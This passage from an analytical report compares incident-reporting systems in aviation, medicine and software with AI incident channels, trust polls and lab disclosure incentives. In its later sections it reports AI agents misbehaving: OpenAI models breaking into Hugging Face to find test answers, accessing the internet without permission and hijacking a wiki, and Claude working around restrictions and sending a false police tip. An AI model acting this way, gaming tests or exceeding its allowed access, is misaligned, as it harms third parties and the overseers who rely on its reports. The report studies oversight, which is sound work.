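Two NASA analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the pilot's name and a date stamp, as proof that the pilot filed the report, removes the name from its own records, and destroys the original report.

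Anonymous reporting is open to mischief and makes it hard to find out more, as Hudson points out in *Drawing the Line*, a report on aviation safety for the Dutch parliament. A confidential system keeps the reporter's name long enough for someone to call with questions, so anyone who files a forged report has to be ready to answer them.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and about 8,800 a month in 2023 (106,087 in total). The growth does not prove that immunity works, because flights also increased and NASA began accepting reports online. Immunity also gives pilots a selfish reason to file if they suspect that the FAA has noticed their mistake. The system has always offered immunity, so there is no earlier period without it to compare. NASA says that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

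Checking has not kept up with the number of reports. In an older article by InvestigateWest, the system's director said the program's funding had been flat since 1997. About 10 part-time experts looked at every report but fully processed only 20%, a step that included contacting the person who filed the report. At that rate, most false reports would not have led to a phone call, though they would not have reached the public database either.

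### Denmark's 2001 law

The most quoted evidence that protection increases reporting comes from Denmark. According to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year before the law changed in 2001 and more than 900 in the first year afterwards.

That comparison is misleading because controllers had previously reported only "separation losses", in which aircraft come too close together. Hudson quotes this explanation from Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, the source of the figures, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider. The 980 reports in the first year covered much more, including the departures from procedure and equipment failures that SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists among the events controllers must now report. On a like-for-like basis, reports of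 separation losses roughly tripled, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

Even that increase has several possible causes, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The law gave controllers immunity if they reported within 72 hours, unless there had been an accident, sabotage or substance abuse. It also made it an offense to reveal who had reported. But the same law made reporting compulsory, with fines for failing to report. Naviair also ran a large briefing campaign and set up an investigation department that told controllers what resulted from their reports.

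Pilots had already been reporting a wider range of problems, so their figures should be easier to compare. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), a paper for an international conference, puts the rise in their reports at more than 75%. But they started from an unusually low level. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of the Danish aviation authority, a freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal the contents of its reports in 1997. Airlines complained, accident investigators stopped sharing extra information with the authority, and in 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996. If pilots' reports also halved and stayed at that level until 2001, a 75% increase would have brought them back to only seven-eighths of their 1996 level.

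The fall in reports after 1997 may be more relevant to attacks on trust than the later rise. Disclosure was apparently enough to make people stop reporting, even though nobody had lied about the authority or the pilots. But this is a single comparison of two years, and Christensen doesn't give the underlying numbers. The later rise was more than early enthusiasm, since the authority received an average of about 3,700 reports a year until March 2007.

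The Danish reports also led to a safety campaign in autumn 2002. They had shown that aircraft or vehicles were getting onto runways when they shouldn't, mainly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Reported cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The campaign probably made pilots more likely to report at first and more careful later, though reports can also fall because people stop filing them.

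### The Dutch prosecutions

The Dutch case is the best-known evidence that prosecution discourages people from reporting incidents. In December 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to brake because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three people from the control tower. The first court fined two and acquitted one, and in 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment. The Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) mentions only two convictions.

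In 2004 FlightGlobal reported that controllers' incident reports had halved after the prosecution, a figure that came from LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control provider. Moxon, also writing for FlightGlobal, reported that the European agency Eurocontrol used the same figure. LVNL (2024) still said that reports "tumbled" after the convictions, and called this one of the few reported cases of its kind.

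The most detailed figures are in a chart in CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide*, published by the industry association for air traffic control providers. It counts reported incidents that controllers had caused:

| Year | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 | 45 |
| 2001 | 36 |
| 2002 | 26 |
| 2003 | 27 |
| 2004 | 45 |

The largest fall is 42%, so "halved" is a slight exaggeration. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between two particular years about one time in 30, and more often if someone picks the lowest year out of five. Reports were also falling before the appeal verdict of November 2002, so the convictions LVNL blames can't explain the whole decline, though the prosecution had begun by 2000. Reports were back at 45 by 2004, two years before Dutch law protected the people who filed them. Controllers may have felt safer once their employer began to support them. They may also have made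 fewer mistakes in 2002 and 2003, which a count of reports can't rule out.

In his master's thesis, *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, Houtman (2009), a former aviation police officer who had moved to LVNL, looked for the same effect elsewhere. Two Dutch airlines had been through criminal investigations after accidents, one of which led to a prosecution. Both said they had seen no fall in reporting. Houtman suggests that controllers, who work with many colleagues during a shift, may spread alarm faster than pilots do. He also interviewed 57 people, mostly from aviation and the justice system, and found that they seldom named fear of prosecution as their first reason for not reporting. Shame and cumbersome procedures also discouraged them.

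Dekker and Laursen describe a much stronger pattern: reports fall dramatically or stop when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who made them. However, they cite Nørbjerg's account of Denmark as part of their evidence for the benefits of confidentiality, so their conclusion is not fully independent of the Danish figures. Together, the Danish and Dutch cases make it likely that exposure discourages reporting, but they are too few and too messy to show by how much.

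Publicity doesn't always have this effect. LVNL has published its serious incidents online for about a decade. Its *Safety Communication* page says controllers accept the practice and the media show little interest. LVNL is describing its own policy, but the contrast with Denmark in 1997 has a plausible explanation. Dutch controllers now have legal protection and know in advance what will become public, whereas the Danes had filed reports without expecting outsiders to read them. An AI company's staff might react like the Danes if someone stole and published a regulator's incident files, even if every document was genuine.

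### Eltroxin and the effect of publicity

Publicity can also produce a surge of reports. About 70,000 New Zealanders took Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, when GlaxoSmithKline moved production from Canada to Germany in 2007. The hormone stayed the same, but the inert ingredients changed, and the tablets looked and reportedly tasted different. According to *The Nocebo Effect*, New Zealand received 14 reports of side effects in 30 years, then more than 1,400 in 18 months.

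In the BMJ article *Thyroxine*, Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2010) describe the complaints about thyroxine tablets as a health scare. The media covered the complaints widely, a pharmacist advocated for the patients, and false rumors spread that the tablets came from India and contained genetically modified ingredients. The nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to, could explain many of the symptoms. People also notice ordinary headaches and tiredness more when the news has given them a possible cause.

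But 1,400 reports is only one for every 50 patients, and some of the reactions were probably real. Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, noted that some patients improved when they stopped the new tablets and got worse again when they restarted. This is fairly good evidence of a physical cause, although patients who know which tablet they are taking can also react to their expectations. More than 40% of the reports came from the public, an unusually high share. A later analysis on Medsafe's website found that doctors and patients described similar cases, and that many patients did not suspect their thyroid tablets at first because they had been stable on them for years.

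Dew et al. therefore argue that the publicity helped. Patients and doctors report only a small fraction of side effects, so the coverage may have brought the number of reports closer to the true number of cases. In Israel, nobody publicized a 2011 change to the ingredients of Eltroxin. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, doctors did not know about the change, so they did not connect their patients' hormone problems with the tablets and reported only some of the cases. Similar changes had already led to hundreds of reports in Denmark and New Zealand, but the company had not passed the warning on.

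So we can't tell from the number of reports how much of the surge was real. A forged leak claiming that a popular AI model had a dangerous flaw could have a similar effect, because users who believed it would look for the flaw and report anything that resembled it. They would be sincere, so checking their identities would not help. An agency that dismissed all the reports as a scare could miss a real problem that people had noticed only because of the forgery.

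### Misuse of the American vaccine database

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) shows how people can use an open database against the institutions that run it. Two federal health agencies have run VAERS since 1990. Anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination, and the agencies publish the reports without first establishing whether the vaccine caused the problem.

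In May 2021 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after COVID-19 vaccination in about four months, or roughly 30 a day. The count came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), to which doctors had to report any death after COVID-19 vaccination, whatever the cause. The country had vaccinated its oldest and sickest people first, and by the end of April about 145 million Americans had received a dose. About 1% of American adults die in an ordinary year, so nearly 28,000 people in a group that size would die each week even without vaccination. VAERS had clearly missed most of the coincidental deaths, and nobody could tell from the raw count whether the vaccines had caused any deaths.

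Some people also have a reason to add entries. Goodman and Nordin reported in Pediatrics in 2006 that most VAERS reports mentioning thimerosal, a preservative that campaigners blamed for autism, were related to lawsuits. In the mid-2000s, an American doctor named Jim Laidler tested whether VAERS would accept a fake report by claiming that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. VAERS accepted it, and deleted it only after someone called him and he agreed. Knowingly filing a false report is a federal crime, but the law doesn't deter people who think they won't be caught.

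The same openness makes the system useful. In 1999, 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies led officials to suspend a new rotavirus vaccine, and later studies confirmed the risk. In April 2021, officials paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare kind of blood clot among nearly 7 million doses. Officials acted quickly because such events were rare and their staff could check the patients' medical records. An AI regulator would usually have only the accused company's logs to check reports against, so if it acted on so few reports, a few good forgeries could fool it.

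Closing the database would stop strangers from misusing it, but also stop independent researchers from finding what officials had missed. Vaccine critics would probably treat the secrecy as proof of a cover-up.

### Flooding and the end of curl's bug bounty

AI-generated reports have already flooded software projects. A small team led by Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws, and by January 2026 it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

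According to Stenberg, more than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. Many of the reports were AI-written and looked professional, and some described code that did not exist. Three or four members of the seven-person security team might each spend half an hour to three hours on a report before rejecting it. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none described a vulnerability. Stenberg ended the rewards at the end of that month to remove the incentive to submit junk.

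The people who sent these reports mostly wanted money and may have believed their chatbots' output, so this was not an attack. That makes the case more worrying in one way, since they came close to overwhelming curl without trying to. It is less worrying in another, because the reward attracted many of them and AI incident offices don't pay for reports. The reports also improved quickly as AI got better. By spring 2026 Stenberg was writing that there was less junk but a huge number of reports, many of them really good, which still took him hours a day.

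A simple example shows why flooding works. Suppose an incident office receives 40 true reports and 10 false ones in a month and can investigate 100. It checks all 50, and a report picked at random is 80% likely to be true. Then an attacker sends 350 more false reports that look just like the others. Only 40 of the 400 reports are now true, so a random report is 10% likely to be true. If the office picks 100 at random, it will find on average:

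40 × 100 ÷ 400 = 10 true reports

The other 30 go unread, even though honest people are reporting as much as before and the office is working twice as hard.

Even imperfect screening helps a great deal. If a quick check discards 90% of the false reports and wrongly discards 10% of the true ones, 36 of each remain. The office can investigate all 72 and so finds 36 of the 40 true reports. But an attacker who learns how the check works can write reports that pass it, and AI makes rewriting easy.

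The office could instead begin with sources it can identify. Suppose 30 of the true reports come from AI companies and 10 from the public, and all the false reports come from the public. The office checks the companies' reports first and has 70 checks left for the other 370, so it will find about 2 of the 10 true reports from the public. That makes about 32 of 40 overall, which is a high rate, but all the true reports it misses come from the public, the only source here for problems the companies chose not to report.

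False reports may not require an attacker. AI agents can file them without being asked, as Anthropic's Claude did when it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026.

### Channels for AI incidents in late 2026

Under SB 53, the California law in force since January 2026, the state's incident office must review reports from frontier developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public. This protects the office from a flood of reports, but it may never read those from the people most likely to expose something a company has hidden. The law does protect employees against retaliation if their job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks.

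New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows the California law but gives developers less time to report incidents. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines that depend on the harm. The White House separately demanded notification in October 2026. Two public databases also collect incidents, one run by a nonprofit and the other by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

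| Channel | Who reports | How fast | What stays confidential | How it screens out false reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers must; the public may | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Reports are exempt from public records requests | Staff must review developers' reports; review of public reports is optional |
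| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Broadly as in California | Left to a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Reports come from known companies, which must follow up with more detail |
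| AI Incident Database | Anyone | No deadline | Little, since entries are public | Editors review submissions and link them to published sources |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Nobody; software collects news stories | No deadline | Nothing, since the stories are already public | Software classifies the stories |

Official channels don't provide a useful count yet. California's first yearly summary is not due until 2027, New York's system has not started, and the EU's rules don't require officials to publish how many reports they receive. The AI Incident Database lists more than 1,000 incidents, but they range from deadly crashes to embarrassing chatbot replies, and the total depends heavily on what journalists cover.

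The official rules also leave out many near misses, which are what aviation systems mainly collect. Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. If a model escaped without hurting or deceiving anyone, its developer might not have to report it. The United crew's narrow escape in 1974 also would not have met a definition requiring injury or death. The EU's code is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

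None of these rules protects developers from penalties when they report, as American aviation rules do for pilots. A company that reports to California has met a legal duty, but it can still be penalized for the incident. There is a good argument for withholding that protection, because a pilot who makes a slip is in a much weaker position than a company that decided to release a dangerous model. Aviation's rules also exclude deliberate violations. But an engineer who made an honest mistake may worry about the company's lawyers as much as about the regulator, and SB 53's protections cover only some employees.

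The public databases have a different weakness because they rely on published stories. A fake incident that fools a news outlet can become an entry with a respectable source. Researchers may then count it, and a correction will help only if someone links it to the original. The EU's code also encourages companies to look for incidents in news reports, social media posts and incident databases. That is sensible, since outsiders often notice failures first, but a convincing fake could then take up a safety team's time even if nobody files a false report.

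## Surveys and the 2026 record: what distrust does to oversight

Distrust of AI companies may improve safety if it makes people demand inspectors, so someone who spreads lies about a company could inadvertently help get it regulated. Polls from 2026 seem to support this, since most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies and want strict rules for them. But inspectors depend on what companies record, admit and let them see, and distrust may affect that too.

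### What Americans said about AI companies

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, has the clearest figures. Among US adults, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

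Young adults were similarly negative in August, when CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Wilkins (2026) reports in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* that most chose "don't trust" for each of the nine executives listed. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir did worst, with 81% distrusting him, and 69% distrusted Sam Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35% trusting him.

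More than three in four respondents distrusted Dario Amodei, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). That is worse than Altman's figure, although Amodei is better known for warning about AI. Amodei is also less famous than Altman, and some respondents may have chosen "don't trust" only because they didn't know who he was. They apparently could not say that they had no opinion, since Nadella's 35% trust and the 65% distrust reported in Internet Info Agency's *Survey* (2026) add up to 100%.

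Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports that 33% of adults told the Pew Research Center in November that they had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest figure for any group Pew asked about. On November 13, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked about trustworthiness instead. These questions measure different things, since someone could think a chief executive is honest and still doubt that they would delay a profitable model.

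*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five random-sample surveys of opinion about AI in general. All five found more negative views than positive, but the size of the gap depended on the wording. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% took it. Roser left out polls of people who sign themselves up, because their results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of young Americans agreed the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in a random sample.

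None of these polls included a question about METR, the UK's AI Security Institute or AI safety researchers. The closest was a CNBC question about who should set the rules for AI. According to Internet Info Agency, 40% chose the federal government, 36% an independent expert body, and 8% wanted no regulation. The expert body was hypothetical and had no donors, opponents or staff with friends at AI companies, so a campaign could ruin METR's reputation without changing any of these figures.

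### Why the polls can't show that distrust leads to rules

We can't even tell from Quinnipiac's totals whether people who distrust AI leaders are more likely to support safety standards than people who trust them. If all of the 24% of adults who trust the leaders support the standards, the other 62 points of support must come from the remaining 76% of adults, or about four in five of them. In that case, people who trust the leaders would be more likely to support the standards. But the totals would also fit if everyone who distrusts the leaders supports the standards and only half of those who trust them do.

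Even a close match between the two answers wouldn't show which caused the other. Someone who fears losing their job to AI may dislike the companies and want rules for the same reason. Someone who already favored regulation may distrust executives for lobbying against it. Quinnipiac's wording probably also raised support for regulation, because the only cost it mentioned was slower development, which most respondents wanted anyway. When asked what AI companies should do, 47% said slow down and 30% said stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

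Changes over time are better evidence, and they don't support a simple link between confidence and support for regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Since an earlier survey, Democrats and Republicans had switched places in how much confidence they expressed, but 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation. Their views on regulation should have diverged if confidence determined support for it. The sample was not random, though, and other events may have brought the two parties' views back together.

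To settle whether distrust increases demand for AI rules, an experiment could have some participants read an accusation against an AI company and then ask all participants about safety standards. Until someone runs one, it is reasonable to think that distrust increases this demand somewhat, but the demand is so widespread that it may not depend on false accusations. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered.

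People who want rules also have to trust someone to enforce them. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of people who distrusted AI companies to use AI responsibly was 14 percentage points higher than the share who trusted them, and the federal government did even worse. So distrust of companies doesn't automatically become trust in a regulator.

Distrust can also make people dismiss companies' proposals for regulating themselves. In a June survey of 1,690 adults, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that only 9.1% thought the rules the industry proposed were mainly meant to protect the public. People may be right to doubt many of those rules, but most will also start out suspicious of a good one.

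### OpenAI's account of the break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). The models had been taking a test of hacking ability and had gone looking for the answers.

Some people suspected that this was a marketing story, which was understandable because an AI company can impress customers by describing how dangerous its product is. OpenAI's post called the hacking abilities involved "state-of-the-art" and encouraged security teams to apply for special access to its models.

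But Hugging Face had reported the break-in five days before OpenAI took responsibility, so OpenAI had not made it up. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added unflattering admissions. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents access the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related problem on July 5 did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed. OpenAI may still have welcomed some of the attention, but that doesn't make the account false.

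METR and Redwood Research published their own findings the same day, and these made the incident look worse. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. People had previously believed that one or two agents carried out the attack. If OpenAI had invited the investigators to reassure the public, their findings worked against that aim.

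OpenAI kept considerable control over the investigation. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined the relevant period as July 7 to 13. According to METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's response were out of scope. OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient.

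Critics argued that such an investigation isn't independent, because OpenAI could remove text and refuse to invite METR back. This criticism is fair, and much of it drew on METR's own description of the terms. Reporters also kept asking questions. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) promised readers the main findings and what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

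It is unclear how these events affected public trust. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March, and 53% did in September, so the break-in and OpenAI's two reports seem to have made little difference to general opinion. But Quinnipiac asked about AI, not OpenAI. Opinion of the industry was also poor before these events. In May, Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

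### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic reported on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

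One case that got particular attention occurred in July, when a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police had good reason to complain, since a false tip could have misdirected a murder investigation. But they had already thrown the tip away and would probably never have learned where it came from. Anthropic therefore gave up more by admitting to the tip than OpenAI did by admitting to a break-in that its victim was already investigating. The police objected to the delay, so the better lesson would be to check sooner, though a cynical executive might conclude that Anthropic should have kept quiet.

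Anthropic also had its own reasons to be candid. OpenAI's disclosures had made reporters and officials curious about what other companies' agents were doing, and a company preparing to go public takes a legal risk if it hides a known problem from investors.

On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Investigating such incidents is part of a regulator's job, but an executive deciding whether to report the next one will see the investigation as a reason not to.

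The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The Commission may have chosen OpenAI and Anthropic because their incidents included attacks on other organizations' systems, not because they admitted to them. Its choice therefore doesn't necessarily show that other companies avoided scrutiny by saying less about their own incidents.

### When honesty costs more than silence

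A 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia shows why a company that never lies might still say nothing. A manager knows how good the company's news is, but investors don't. Investors assume that a silent company's news is about average for silent companies, so if speaking costs nothing, companies with better news disclose it. That lowers the average, so the next-best companies speak up too, and this continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by speaking.

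Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure, such as revealing something useful to competitors. The process then stops early, at the company for which speaking and silence are equally good. If *x* is that company's score and *c* is the cost of disclosure:

*x* − *c* = average score of the silent companies

Suppose that AI labs' safety records are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that disclosing a record carries a penalty of *c* points, and that outsiders assume a silent lab has the average record of all silent labs. If the labs below *x* stay silent, their average is *x* ÷ 2. A lab at *x* does equally well either way, so *x* − *c* = *x* ÷ 2, which gives *x* = 2*c*. With a penalty of 6, labs that score below 12 stay silent, and they average 6. With a penalty of 15, all those below 30 stay silent, and they average 15. An attacker who raises the penalty therefore makes silence less informative and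 helps the worst labs by grouping them with better ones.

In Verrecchia's model, investors know that the company has something to report. The public often doesn't know that an AI system has failed, so a second calculation better fits a lab's choice. Suppose a lab that hides a failure has a 20% chance of being exposed, and would lose 50 if it were. Its average loss from hiding the failure is then 0.2 × 50 = 10. A lab that would lose 6 by admitting the failure will disclose it, and a lab that would lose 15 will hide it. If audits raise the chance of exposure to 50%, the average loss from hiding rises to 25, and the second lab will disclose too.

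Distrust can push the decision either way, as some variations on these numbers show:

| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 6 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | Disclose |
| Opponents exploit the admission | 15 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | Hide |
| Opponents exploit it, but audits are stronger | 15 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | Disclose |
| Opponents exploit it, but the public punishes cover-ups twice as hard | 15 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Disclose |
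| General hostility adds 10 to both losses | 16 | 0.2 × 60 = 12 | Hide |
| The public dismisses half of true exposures as fakes | 6 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | Hide |

General hostility gives labs a reason to hide failures, because a lab that discloses is sure to face it, while a lab that hides faces it only one time in five. So the idea that distrust helps safety is partly right. Distrust encourages honesty if people are much angrier about cover-ups than admissions, but not if they treat the two alike. The last row shows an effect of the liar's dividend. Forgeries can tempt a lab to hide a real failure even if they never mention that lab.

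The numbers are invented, and executives also respond to law, conscience and their own staff. Still, the model fits some of what OpenAI did. The company disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which was likely to come out, but did not report its agents' hijacking of a German wiki. But it may simply have thought the wiki unimportant. Anthropic's admission about the police tip fits less well, unless the company highly valued a reputation for candor or expected someone to find out.

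A lab can also avoid the choice by not looking for failures. According to PulseAugur, METR has acknowledged that disclosure rules could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. Audits help here only if the auditors can run their own tests, because a lab has no records of tests it never ran.

### METR inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator makes exposure more likely only if it can see the evidence and report what it saw. METR's longest assignment in 2026 gave it much more access to evidence than freedom to report on it.

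According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's work on building better AI. That speedup matters because safety measures might not keep up. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

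METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, based on Anthropic's benchmark scores, was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup.

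Readers would want to see the evidence behind results this uncertain, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. That is a sensible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment.

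METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. It included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, and can see that Anthropic did not stop METR from stating its main conclusions.

The redactions were much lighter in METR's other work that year:

| Work | What METR saw | What the companies removed |
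| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot assessment of four companies, February to March | Non-public information and internal models | Nothing important, except where METR said so |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Six days on site at OpenAI | Nothing important, except where METR said so |
| Review of one section of Anthropic's risk report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Nothing |
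| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Most of the most informative evidence |

The statements about the first two come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and from the opening of the August report, which beSpacific reproduces in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It used neither that power nor its right to redact. The formal terms had therefore improved by November, but the public saw less of what METR relied on. That may be unavoidable, since an evaluator who gets closer to a company's research will see more of its secrets.

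The public still learned something new from the access. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement, though not false, made the company sound more certain than it was.

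METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

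These disagreements are good evidence that METR will criticize a company that hosts it, but they can't show that it judged the hidden evidence correctly. If someone accused METR of bias over the November report, METR could not answer by publishing the data, and Anthropic's word would not persuade anyone who thought the two organizations were too close. An attacker could easily describe the redactions as a cover-up without forging anything.

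A theft of a company's secrets from METR could be worse, because hackers could use them in a tainted leak. METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had two security incidents that spring. In one, attackers stole a credential and used up about $600,000 worth of free credits for public AI models. In the other, hackers who seemed to want money and access to advanced models probed its systems and tried to trick its staff. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

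### From lost trust to weaker oversight

Distrust could weaken oversight in several ways. Below, each is *observed* if a documented case shows distrust or an attack having that effect, *inferred* if related evidence makes the effect likely, and *speculative* if the effect is possible but nobody has shown an example.

Fear of hostile publicity may make companies disclose less, but this is an inference. OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki, though nobody has shown that such fear was the reason. The effect is plausible because Danish aviation reports fell after officials had to reveal their contents, and because a company deciding whether to disclose will weigh what it could gain and lose. But OpenAI and Anthropic made their most embarrassing admissions of the year while about three-quarters of Americans distrusted the industry's leaders. Low trust alone evidently doesn't silence companies,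 but they might stay silent if a particular admission suddenly became more damaging to make.

**Evaluators losing access (speculative).** So far, the evidence suggests that public attacks don't lead companies to remove evaluators. METR worked inside Anthropic throughout September, when hostile posts about METR multiplied, and stayed until the end of October. But Anthropic had just praised METR in public and would have looked foolish removing it. A company less invested in its relationship with an evaluator could use a smear as an excuse to end it, and no law would require the company to explain.

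Evaluators outside AI have lost standing after attacks on their credibility, which suggests that AI evaluators could too. The Stanford Internet Observatory lost its election work after years of accusations, lawsuits and subpoenas, although expiring grants also played a part. METR may be more vulnerable in one respect, because its most important evidence is secret, while the observatory studied public posts that other people could look up.

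**Ignored warnings (inferred).** David Sacks and others answered warnings about AI by pointing to the donors behind safety groups, and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. These attacks may not have changed anyone's mind, since the administration already favored light regulation. Jacob Coxon's warning also led dozens of members of Congress to call for action while critics were attacking him. A dull, technical warning from an evaluator is probably more likely to be ignored, because few people will read it unless they already trust its author. METR wants companies to log agents' misbehavior systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases. Those investigations will do little for oversight if officials have come to see the researchers as activists.

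**Staff leaving (speculative for AI).** Phil Jones stepped down during the investigations into his climate research unit, but no study shows whether attacks drive people out of AI evaluators. People who can test the most capable models could earn far more at the companies that build them, so an evaluator might lose staff to a campaign of abuse more easily than a university would. Departures would also be hard to interpret, because people who leave over the abuse may say they left for a better salary.

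Attacks on public trust could lead voters to see a testing agency as belonging to one party, though this effect is speculative. The other party's supporters would then disregard its findings, and the next administration might replace its leaders or ignore its work. Critics already doubt the independence of CAISSI, the US government's own evaluator, because it reports informally to the White House, but nobody has shown that a smear led to that arrangement. The Rutgers survey is somewhat reassuring, since majorities in both parties still want strict regulation. But it also shows how quickly the parties can switch positions on AI, so an agency that relied on one party's support could lose it.

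## Evidence on protecting deserved trust

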